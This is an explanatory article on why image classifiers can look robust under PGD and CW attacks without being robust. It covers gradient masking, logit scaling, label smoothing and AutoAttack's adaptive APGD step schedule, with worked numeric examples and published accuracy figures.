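# AutoAttack and RayS: testing image classifiers that look robust under PGD and CW attacks

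## How do PGD and CW attacks measure robustness?

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, and they share a weakness that Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2013. An attacker can make the network mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that a person sees no difference. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example.

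Anyone who runs a spam filter or a malware detector has reason to worry about adversarial inputs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that attacks can also help find worst-case failures that nobody intends. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of finding the failure, whereas an adversary who searches for it may well find it.

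Researchers usually test defences by attacking them. Projected gradient descent (PGD) and CW, named after its inventors' initials, became the standard attacks. In 2020, two papers showed that some models with excellent scores under both were much weaker than they looked. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) used AutoAttack, a set of four attacks. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) used an attack that needs only the model's predicted labels. Understanding how a good score could mislead requires knowing what PGD and CW compute.

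### What the attacker may change

A network takes a picture as a list of numbers. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of colour pictures in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. The network uses these numbers to compute a raw score for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest logit as the label. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one and keeps their order.

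A threat model makes "so slightly that a person sees no difference" exact enough to test by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. The goal here is usually to get any wrong label (an untargeted attack), though a targeted attack aims for one particular wrong label. The capability is a limit, ε, on the distance between the original picture and the altered one. Most papers measure that distance with the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

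The usual l∞ limit for CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255, which lets an attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below zero. All 3,072 values in an image can change this much at once. If they all change by the full 8, the l∞ distance is still 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the l2 distance is about 1.74. An l2 limit instead lets an attacker concentrate most of the change in a handful of pixels.

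Real attackers don't have to keep to such limits. Carlini and colleagues call the l-norm threat model highly limited, but argue that a model that fails even under it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions, and that a precise limit makes a claim of robustness falsifiable.

### One step of PGD

What the attacker wants to know is whether the label is wrong, yes or no. That makes a hopeless guide for a search, because the answer stays "no" over whole regions and gives no hint of which way to go. So attackers put a surrogate loss L in its place, a smoother function that tends to rise as the network comes closer to a mistake. The attack on a picture x with true label y then becomes a constrained maximisation:

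maximise L(x′, y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, with every value of x′ a valid colour value

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard way to attempt this. PGD repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

The gradient ∇L has one entry for each of the 3,072 values, which measures how fast the loss would change if that value rose a little. PGD commonly starts from a random point inside the allowed region, so the red value of 120 might start at 125. If its gradient entry is 0.0003, more red increases the loss. The sign function keeps only the plus sign, so with a step size α of 2, the value moves to 127. If the entry is positive again at the next step, the value moves to 129, and the projection Π brings it back to the limit of 128. The other 3,071 values move at the same time, each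 according to the sign of its own gradient entry. After a fixed number of steps, the attacker checks the label. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of size ε.

PGD can stop at a local maximum where the loss is well below the highest value an attack could reach. Mądry and colleagues checked for this by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five example pictures from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The runs ended in many different places, but the final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and described PGD as a "universal" first-order adversary. This is good evidence for the networks they tested, but they had trained those networks themselves, and it is weak evidence about defences that others build differently.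 Even on their own MNIST model, the result depended on PGD's settings. Accuracy was 93.2% under 40 steps from one starting point and 89.3% under 100 steps from each of 20 starting points.

### What the two losses reward

PGD needs a loss to climb, and the default is cross-entropy, the same function that most classifiers minimise in training. With z for the logits, p for the probabilities and K classes, it is

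CE(x, y) = −log p_y = −z_y + log(e^z_1 + … + e^z_K)

Cross-entropy rises whenever the correct class loses probability, and it makes no difference which other classes pick that probability up. The CW loss looks only at the correct class and its strongest rival:

CW(x, y) = −z_y + (largest z_i among the classes i ≠ y)

The CW loss is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the correct class. It is negative when the network is right and positive when a wrong class scores higher, so, as Croce and Hein point out, it directly reflects the classifier's decision. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, and no single value of it separates right answers from wrong ones. With ten classes, a probability above 0.5 for the correct class guarantees a right answer and one below 0.1 guarantees a wrong answer, but with a probability in between, the answer could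 be either.

Suppose an attack has produced two altered pictures, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 on both. On the first, a single wrong class has a probability of 0.49. On the second, nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.5 equally. Cross-entropy is 0.69 for both, although the first picture is much closer to being misclassified. The CW loss does reflect this difference, at about −0.02 for the first and −2.2 for the second. Chen and Gu raise this objection to cross-entropy, but they add that one can construct similar cases against the CW loss, so neither function is what the attacker actually cares about.

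How much the choice of loss matters depends on the model. On the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 20 steps of PGD on cross-entropy left 45.8% accuracy and 30 steps on the CW loss left 46.8%, a difference of only one percentage point.

### Two attacks with one name

The name "CW attack" covers two procedures, and mixing them up causes real trouble. The original comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which most authors date to its conference publication in 2017. It has no ε. It looks for the smallest change δ that produces a chosen wrong label t, by solving

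minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( (largest z_i among i ≠ t) − z_t, −κ )

The first term keeps the change small (the l2 version squares it). The second raises the target class's score above the others, and κ sets the required margin; Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0. The constant c balances the two terms, and they found it by 20 rounds of binary search, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each round. A change of variables through the tanh function keeps all colour values valid. They tried seven candidates for f, and the best found changes about a third the size of those found by the worst, cross-entropy, which had been the most common suggestion until then. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attack had a 100% success rate against it.

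Most later papers use "CW" to mean PGD with the CW loss in place of cross-entropy. Mądry and colleagues already used the label this way, and Chen and Gu say in a footnote that they do too. Their CW runs take 20 or 100 PGD steps of size 0.007 within ε = 0.031. *AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark of gradient-based attacks, classifies PGD as a fixed-budget attack, which searches for an error within a given ε, and the original CW attack as a minimum-norm attack, which searches for the smallest change that causes an error. For each picture, a fixed-budget attack yields a yes or no, while a minimum-norm attack yields a distance. One can convert distances into a score at a given ε by counting the pictures whose distance exceeds it, but this is only fair if the attack minimised the same norm that ε is measured in.

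### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacked pictures, is the defence that has held up best under these attacks. In Mądry and colleagues' version, PGD alters each training picture to raise the loss, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures. Formally, it seeks the weights that minimise the average, over training pictures, of the maximum loss within ε. For CIFAR-10 they used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 87.3%, from 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training.

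Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, turned this price into a dial. They split the robust error into natural error (pictures the model gets wrong anyway) and boundary error (pictures it gets right, but which lie within ε of a change of label). Their method, TRADES, minimises

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)), with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x

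The second term compares the prediction on the altered picture with the prediction on the original, without using the true label. On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 91.3% to 81.7%.

Zhang and colleagues' results also show how the name CW can confuse readers. Their larger TRADES model, with 1/λ = 6, keeps 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD and 81.24% under an attack they list as "C&W", without saying which variant. Its ordinary accuracy is 84.92%, so a reader might conclude that CW barely lowers it. But when Chen and Gu attacked a TRADES model with 20 steps of PGD on the CW loss, its accuracy fell to 55.6%. Zhang and colleagues probably ran the original l2 attack and then applied an l∞ limit to its results, which the attack was not designed to meet. Their figures for DeepFool,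 another minimum-norm attack, fit this explanation, with 61.38% accuracy under its l∞ form and 81.55% under its l2 form.

### What the attacker can see

PGD and both kinds of CW are white-box attacks, which need the model's weights to compute a gradient. A score-based attack gets only the logits or probabilities for the pictures it submits. It can still calculate a loss from these, and it finds which way the loss rises by trying small changes. A hard-label attack, such as RayS, gets only the predicted label, so a small change to the picture gives no information unless the label flips. (Chen and Gu use "black-box" only for score-based attacks, while other authors use it for hard-label attacks too.) Hard-label attacks need many more queries, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defence has fewer ways of blocking them by accident.

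Few real attackers have a copy of the model's weights, but researchers assume they do because a defence that relies on keeping its design secret fails once the secret is out. Cryptographers assume attackers know a system's design for the same reason. A white-box attacker also knows everything the other two attackers know, so it should do at least as well. When a weaker attacker does better, researchers usually suspect gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients don't help an attacker find them.

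### Why the score is only an upper bound

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. If a model labels 870 of 1,000 test pictures correctly and an attack finds adversarial examples for 400 of those, 470 remain, so robust accuracy is 47%.

Each of the 400 successes produced a picture that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and feeding it to the model to see the wrong label. A failure shows only that one search didn't find such a picture. At ε = 8/255 a colour value can take up to 17 whole-number settings, so the allowed region around one CIFAR-10 picture holds as many as 17^3072 pictures, roughly a 1 followed by 3,780 zeros. Twenty steps of PGD try about twenty of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that a defender has to show that no attack works,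 while an attacker needs only one that does.

True robust accuracy on the test pictures can therefore be lower than the measured figure, but not higher. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty, so the last figure is the best estimate of the three. Carlini and colleagues recommend using several attacks and counting a picture as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under every one. This gives a tighter bound than any single attack.

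A lower bound on robustness requires a mathematical proof that no adversarial example exists within ε of a given picture. Such proofs are sound, but they often take too much computation even for networks of modest size, and each proof covers only one picture. Most defences therefore have only the upper bound, and its usefulness depends on how thoroughly the attack searched. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) state an informal theorem in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*: for any attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust. This applies to PGD and CW too, so a model that merely defeats these two attacks can get the same score as one that has no adversarial examples.

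## Why can a model resist PGD and CW without being robust?

PGD fails when its gradient is missing or misleading, whichever loss it uses. This problem, called gradient masking, can come from the network's design, its training or the computer's arithmetic. Badly chosen attack settings can also inflate a model's robustness score.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations that were all said to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The remaining two used adversarial training.

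### Components without a useful gradient

Suppose a filter rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the picture reaches the network. A value of 122 becomes 128. Raising it to 123 doesn't change the output, so the derivative is zero. Lowering it to 119, well within the usual limit of 8, changes the output to 112. An attacker could exploit that jump, but PGD misses it because it relies on the gradient, which is zero. Athalye and colleagues call such gradients shattered. The CW loss doesn't help, because its gradient passes through the same filter.

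Their remedy keeps the filter when computing the network's output, but assumes the filter returns its input unchanged when computing the gradient. This makes the gradient slightly wrong at each step, so the attack often needs more steps, but it works as long as the filter's output stays close to its input. Leaving the filter out of both computations worked far worse on one defence and not at all on another.

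Other defences randomly transform the picture before classifying it. A gradient then describes only one random draw, and the gradient for the next draw may point elsewhere. Averaging the gradient over many draws gives a direction that works for most of them. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues retested one such defence on 100 pictures in *Indicators of Attack Failure*. Its accuracy was 32% under the original attack and 0% once they had averaged over draws, run more steps and fixed a bug. A similar repair to the attack on k-winners-take-all, a defence whose output jumps as the input changes, cut its accuracy from 67% to 9%.

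A few of the 2018 defences ran each picture through a long optimisation loop before classifying it. Differentiating through the loop tends to make the gradient vanish or explode, so the attackers used a change of variables that avoids it.

### Confidence so high that the gradient becomes zero

A network without any such component can lose its gradient too, if the attacker uses cross-entropy. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct logit z_y is p_y − 1, and with respect to any other logit z_i it is p_i. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the picture is

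∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i, summed over the classes i ≠ y

Because the probabilities add up to one, this is the same as Σ p_i ∇(z_i − z_y). Each wrong class adds a term that pushes the input towards that class, weighted by the class's probability. When the network is almost certain of the correct class, all these weights are tiny. Their size wouldn't matter in exact arithmetic, because l∞ PGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. But most networks run in single precision, which rounds positive numbers below about 10^−45 to zero.

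Take three classes with logits (10, 8, 2), of which the first is correct. The probabilities are about 0.8805, 0.1192 and 0.0003, and PGD has a direction to follow. Now multiply the logits by 100. The ranking is the same, so the network gives every picture the same label as before. But the probabilities of the wrong classes now depend on e^−200 and e^−800, or roughly 10^−87 and 10^−347. The computer stores both as zero, the probabilities become exactly 1, 0 and 0, and the gradient is

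(1 − 1) ∇z_1 + 0 · ∇z_2 + 0 · ∇z_3 = 0

The sign of a zero gradient is zero, so PGD never leaves its starting point. The gradient vanishes at logit gaps well below 200. Once the correct logit leads by about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1, and the gradient term that would lower the correct class's score becomes zero. At a lead of about 104, the remaining terms also become zero.

The CW loss still works after this rescaling. In the example, it goes from −2 to −200 and its gradient becomes 100 times as large, but the gradient's signs don't change, so PGD takes the same steps as before. Croce and Hein point out that the CW loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too.

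They demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019. They ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy with the logits divided by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. With the original logits, nearly every gradient entry was zero and the attack had almost no effect. Dividing the logits made the attack work, even though it doesn't change any of the network's predicted labels.

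Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the same network with the cross-entropy loss and the CW loss. Its accuracy was 81.30% on unaltered pictures, 79.12% after 100 steps with cross-entropy, and 40.07% after 100 steps with the CW loss. Testing with the CW loss as well therefore reveals that about half of the robustness measured with cross-entropy was an artefact.

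Defensive distillation, which the original CW attack broke, had the same flaw. When Pintor and colleagues repeated the evaluation, accuracy fell from 95% to 1% once the attack used the logits instead of the softmax output.

### Logits on an unhelpful scale

The scale of the logits can mislead PGD even when nothing rounds to zero. Yu and colleagues write out what happens when an attacker multiplies the logits by a constant c:

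∇CE(c·z, y) = c · Σ p_i(c) ∇(z_i − z_y), summed over the classes i ≠ y

Here p_i(c) is the probability of class i after the multiplication. The c in front doesn't affect the signs of the wrong classes' pushes, but the new probabilities change their relative strength. For example, a network with ten classes might give the correct class a logit of 1.0, its strongest rival 0.8 and the other eight classes 0.5 each. At c = 1, the strongest rival gets only 14% of the wrong classes' total weight, so PGD mostly pushes toward the eight classes that are further behind. At c = 10, the strongest rival gets 72%.

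This probably explains what happened to GAIRAT (geometry-aware instance-reweighted adversarial training). GAIRAT counts the PGD steps needed to make the network misclassify each training picture, and gives more weight to pictures that need fewer. Its inventors reported 53.76% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD, compared with the 46.73% reported for ordinary adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) multiplied the logits by 10 before computing the attack's loss. This change alone reduced GAIRAT's accuracy from about 55% to 44%. Of the factors they tried, from 0.01 to 100, 10 reduced it the most. The same factor weakened the attack on the ordinary adversarially trained network, whose accuracy rose to 52.61%. When each network is attacked with the factor that lowers its accuracy most,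 GAIRAT scores about three points below ordinary adversarial training, the method it was supposed to improve on.

Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restored the gradient, and they compare this with Croce and Hein's experiment. But Croce and Hein had to divide the logits, and multiplying them brings the gradient closer to zero once the network is confident. When the logits are small, multiplying them can make the gradient larger, but the gradient's size doesn't affect PGD's steps. It seems more likely that the multiplication helped the attack by shifting the gradient's weight towards the strongest rival class.

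Two related defences, MART and MMA, also treat some training images as more important than others. In *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training*, Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) trained the same small network with all of these methods. Nearly all of them did better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but under AutoAttack ordinary adversarial training kept 48.0% accuracy, compared with 46.9% for MART, 37.7% for GAIRAT and 37.2% for MMA.

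Kanai and colleagues measured the gap between the correct logit and the largest other logit on the training images. Ordinary adversarial training produced two groups of images, one with small gaps and one with large gaps. The other methods produced a single group with gaps close to zero. These methods were meant to help the network with hard images, but they mostly reduced the gaps on easy ones.

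Scale can't fully explain why MMA resists these attacks. Yu and colleagues built a loss that recalculates the best factor c at every step, and it left an MMA network with 47.05% accuracy, hardly less than the 47.69% left by plain cross-entropy. The CW loss did slightly worse, at 48.66%, while AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 39.76%. The CW loss pushes only towards the wrong class that currently scores highest, and on some images the attack may need to target a different class to succeed.

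An unhelpful logit scale makes even sound models look slightly more robust than they are. The TRADES network kept 55.21% accuracy after 100 attack steps with cross-entropy, 53.27% with the rescaled loss and 53.08% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues attribute such improvements in the attack to smaller rounding errors, but rescaling also redistributes weight among the wrong classes, so either effect could be the cause.

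### Label smoothing

A classifier normally learns from targets of 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. Label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence, gives the correct class a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other class α/K, where K is the number of classes and α is the amount of smoothing. With ten classes and an extreme α of 0.9, the targets are 0.19 and 0.09.

In 2019, label smoothing looked like a defence that needed little extra computation. *Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (Goibert, 2019) reported that it helped against several attacks, including CW. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues, 2019) combined either label smoothing or a penalty on large logits with random noise in the training images. It reported about 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under white-box attack, compared with about 47% for adversarial training, without training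 on adversarial examples.

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, pushed the idea to α = 0.9 and tested the result with stronger attacks. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10, with an adversarially trained network for comparison:

| Attack | Label smoothing only | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| PGD, 20 steps, cross-entropy | 74.83% | 51.24% |
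| PGD, 20 steps, CW loss | 74.10% | 50.73% |
| CW-type loss, a new target class at each restart | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| PGD from more varied starting points | 0.15% | 49.13% |

A tester who saw only the first three rows would have reported a huge advance. The CW loss does not expose the weakness here, and the logits suggest why. To match targets of 0.19 for the correct class and 0.09 for each wrong class, the network has to put every wrong logit about 0.75 below the correct one. Fu and colleagues did measure logits between roughly −0.08 and 0.7, compared with −5 to 15 for a network trained without smoothing. Because the nine wrong classes have nearly equal logits, cross-entropy pushes toward all nine at once, and the CW loss picks one almost arbitrarily. Targeting one class at a time helped a lot, but new starting points and larger steps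 helped more, so PGD was also getting stuck near where it began.

*Guidance Through Surrogate* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2022) introduced a defence called Mask-AT to show how easily an adversarially trained model can look robust without being so. Mask-AT adds a lot of random noise to each training picture, takes a single FGSM step and trains on the result with smoothed labels. Without smoothing, the network's accuracy under 20-step PGD was 0%. Increasing only the smoothing raised it to about 75%.

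To check whether this apparent robustness was real, they designed an attack guided by directions from a second network with reliable gradients. On a larger Mask-AT network, accuracy was 72.9% after 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 64.6% with the CW loss, but only 29.7% after 50 steps of the guided attack. They argue that the same effect accounts for part of the score of feature scattering, a published defence that also smooths labels.

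Label smoothing seems to be a problem mainly when it is combined with weak adversarial training or none at all. When Naseer and colleagues trained with ten attack steps per picture, the masking largely disappeared. A network they trained with Mądry and colleagues' method and heavy smoothing kept 46.8% accuracy under PGD and 44.7% under the guided attack, which is an ordinary gap.

### A badly chosen step size

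PGD can also fail on a network with good gradients if the step size is poorly chosen. With ε = 8 and a step size of 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, 20 steps can move a colour value by at most 2 of the allowed 8. With a step size of 16, or 2ε, every value with a nonzero gradient jumps to one edge of its allowed range at each step, so PGD skips the values in between.

Croce and Hein ran PGD with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of published models and found that the best step size varied from model to model. The largest did much worse than the others on most models but worked best on some whose gradients were probably masked. On those models, PGD with such large steps amounts to what they call an "informed random search". Switching to the CW loss doesn't remove the dependence on step size, because the attack still takes the same steps.

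Running the attack for longer doesn't necessarily help. On adversarially trained networks, Croce and Hein found that the loss levelled off after a few steps unless the step size was tiny, and tiny steps didn't give better final results. Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network kept 64.01% accuracy under 10 steps of ε/5 but 74.83% under 20 steps of ε/10, so doubling the number of steps and halving their size made the attack weaker.

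Sometimes the attack fails because it runs for too few steps. Pintor and colleagues retested an ensemble defence whose inventors had attacked it with only 10 steps, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 0% with 100. They also found a bug in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries. The code returned the last image of the search even if the network had misclassified an earlier one, so some successful attacks were recorded as failures.

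### Training runs that go wrong by chance

None of this requires an unusual defence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks with TRADES on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They repeated the training with the same settings and a different random seed, and some of the runs came out very differently:

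| Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| Square Attack (score-based) | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

The unstable network is more accurate than the other on both unaltered images and images attacked with PGD, though it is only about half as robust. Researchers routinely use this kind of PGD score to choose between saved versions of a network.

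Li and colleagues called a training run unstable if accuracy under PGD exceeded accuracy under Square Attack by at least eight percentage points. When each weight update used a batch of 256 pictures, 7 of 10 runs were unstable if the robustness weight 1/λ was 3, all 10 if it was 1, and none if it was 6, the value Zhang and colleagues used for their larger model. Smaller batches and higher learning rates made instability more common.

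When the researchers plotted the loss around a test picture, the surface was smooth for the regular network and jagged for the unstable one. On a jagged surface, the uphill direction at one point is a poor guide to the uphill direction at the next. They suspect that the network learns to defeat the specific attack that TRADES uses in training. In some epochs of an unstable run, the network classified attacked training pictures more accurately than unaltered ones, whereas a working attack should reduce accuracy. Some runs later recovered without intervention.

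The CW loss itself wasn't tested on this network. AutoAttack's PGD with the DLR loss, a rescaled relative of the CW loss, left the network with 18.85% accuracy, well above the 12.15% under Square Attack. The CW loss would probably have overestimated the network's robustness too.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masked gradients. The most useful is that a white-box attack does worse than an attack with less access to the model. On Atzmon and colleagues' network, the black-box Square Attack reduced accuracy to 47.99%, while AutoAttack's PGD with cross-entropy reduced it only to 79.67%. Adversarial examples computed on a different network can expose masking in the same way. Fu and colleagues' label-smoothed network couldn't withstand examples computed on an undefended network.

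A single-step attack should not succeed more often than a multi-step one, but it did against the label-smoothed network, where accuracy was 67.17% under FGSM and 74.83% under 20-step PGD. Similarly, if PGD finds no adversarial example within ε of an input, testing 100,000 random points in that region should not find one either.

The last two symptoms appear when the tester raises ε. A much larger ε should make the attack succeed much more often, and with no limit it should succeed every time, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with one of a truck. Pintor and colleagues ran AutoAttack's PGD without a limit on ten pictures for each of six well-regarded models, and it failed on some pictures for every model. They concluded that all six evaluations were unreliable. That may be too harsh, since two quite different tests agree closely on one of the six, a model by Carmon and colleagues.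 Yu and colleagues measured 59.70% robust accuracy for it with their rescaled loss and list 59.53% for AutoAttack.

A model can also have masked gradients without showing any of these symptoms. Athalye and colleagues acknowledged this possibility in 2018, and Naseer and colleagues found that defences with heavy label smoothing generally pass the tests. GAIRAT looked robust because its accuracy barely changed even under 200 very fine steps of PGD, but changing the loss lowered its accuracy.

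## How do AutoAttack's two gradient attacks improve on PGD?

A tester using PGD must choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice of either can make a weak model look robust. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to adjust its own step size during the search, so the tester sets only the number of steps. AutoAttack runs APGD with two losses, cross-entropy and the difference of logits ratio (DLR). DLR is a new loss, and AutoAttack uses it to target one wrong class at a time.

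### One step of APGD

APGD starts each step with an ordinary PGD update of step size η. PGD would continue from the resulting point, w, but APGD uses it to compute a different one:

w = Π[ x(t) + η · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · (w − x(t)) + (1 − α) · (x(t) − x(t−1)) ], with α = 0.75

APGD goes three quarters of the way to w and adds a quarter of its previous move, called momentum. The first step has no previous move, so it goes all the way to w. The step size starts at 2ε, the full width of the allowed range.

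With ε = 8, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. If the search starts at 125 and the gradient entry is positive, a step of 16 leads to 141, which the projection brings back to 128. If the entry is now negative, plain PGD would move to w = 112, at the other edge of the range, while APGD moves to 128 − 12 + 0.75 = 116.75. If the entry then turns positive again, APGD's next value is about 122.4. Momentum therefore lets the search reach values inside the range even while the steps are very long.

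Croce and Hein's results suggest that momentum helps mainly when the steps are long. They attacked the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with PGD on cross-entropy. With steps of 2ε, accuracy under attack was 46.46% without momentum and 44.99% with it. With steps of ε/4, momentum made almost no difference (44.83% and 44.81%).

### When APGD shortens its steps

APGD begins with long steps so that the search can reach distant parts of the allowed region. If it began with short steps, the search could get stuck near a low peak of the loss. But long steps overshoot peaks, so at certain checkpoints APGD halves the step size if the search is going badly, which lets it climb a peak more accurately.

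The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps. Each later interval is three percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6%. If q(j) is the length of interval j as a share of a budget of N steps, then

q(1) = 0.22, every later q(j) is the larger of q(j−1) − 0.03 and 0.06, and checkpoint j = N · (q(1) + … + q(j)), rounded up

Each APGD run in AutoAttack has 100 steps, with checkpoints at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The intervals shrink from 22 steps to 6.

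At a checkpoint, APGD halves η if either of these conditions holds:

1. The loss rose on fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
2. APGD did not halve η at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since then.

For instance, the search keeps its initial step size past step 22 only if the loss rose on at least 17 of the first 22 steps. Counting rises isn't enough, because the search can cycle through three small rises and one large fall, so that the loss rises on 75% of the steps with no overall gain. The second condition detects such cycles.

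Whenever APGD halves η, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far and continues from there. Shorter steps can explore only a small area, so it makes sense to take them around the best point. If APGD halves η at all eight checkpoints, the step shrinks from 16 to 1/16 on the 0–255 scale. The step may stay at 16 almost to the end if the search keeps making progress on a picture.

APGD's checkpoints depend on its total number of steps, so with a budget of 1,000 it takes at least the first 220 at its initial step size. PGD with a fixed step size takes the same 20th step whether its budget is 20 steps or 1,000. Croce and Hein found that with a larger budget, the loss under APGD rises more slowly at first but ends up higher.

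The version of APGD in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, includes some practical details that the formulas leave out. It keeps a separate step size for each picture, so a search that stalls on one doesn't slow down the others. It also saves any misclassified picture it finds, which avoids the bug that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of several libraries. But by default it takes only 10 steps, a tenth of what AutoAttack uses, and with so few steps it can halve the step size at nearly every one. This makes the default attack much weaker than AutoAttack's version.

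### APGD against fixed step sizes

Before APGD, researchers looked for a good fixed step size by trial and error. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced another AutoAttack component, compared six step sizes from ε to ε/75. The best on average was ε/10 under the l∞ norm, ε/4 under l2 and ε/2 under l1 (the sum of the absolute changes).

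Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, found that a step size of ε/10 combined with cross-entropy was never the best choice on any dataset or model they had tried over a year. They preferred Adam, an optimiser that scales the step for each colour value separately, with a step size that is divided by ten halfway through the attack and again after three quarters of the steps. Like APGD's schedule, this one has long and short steps, but it is the same for every picture, and they warned that testers still need to tune it for each model.

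Croce and Hein first compared APGD with PGD on four networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps, using seven step sizes from 2ε to ε/100. APGD reached a higher cross-entropy loss than PGD with any of these step sizes at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps, and it almost always reduced the networks' accuracy more.

The larger comparison covered 43 published models trained to withstand l∞ attacks. It included six variants of PGD, with or without momentum and with step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 or 2ε. Every attack used 100 iterations and five random starting points.

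| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six PGD variants | Average accuracy, best single PGD variant | Average accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The best single variant for all three losses was PGD with momentum and steps of ε/4. APGD's number of wins is impressive because it had to beat the best of six attacks on each model, and those six together used six times as many steps. The margins are less impressive, averaging less than a point of accuracy with cross-entropy or CW and about two points with DLR. For Mądry and colleagues' conventional adversarially trained network, the gain with cross-entropy was a quarter of a point, from 44.81% to 44.56%.

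APGD helps considerably when the usual step size is badly wrong for a model. A network by Mustafa and colleagues kept 17.04% accuracy under plain PGD with cross-entropy loss and steps of ε/10, but only 4.39% with steps of 2ε. APGD reduced accuracy to 4.48% without any tuning of the step size for this network. A tester who runs PGD with several step sizes and keeps the best result gets much of the same benefit, but needs several times as much computation.

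APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models whose gradients are probably masked, where steps of 2ε work best. One of two networks by Wang and Zhang kept 61.03% accuracy under PGD with steps of this size and 67.77% under APGD, both with cross-entropy loss. APGD starts with the same step size but shortens its steps when the loss stops rising, and on these models continuing to take long steps finds more errors.

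Step size hardly matters under the l2 norm. On six models trained for l2 robustness, APGD and all six PGD variants came within half a point of each other when they used the same loss.

### A loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits

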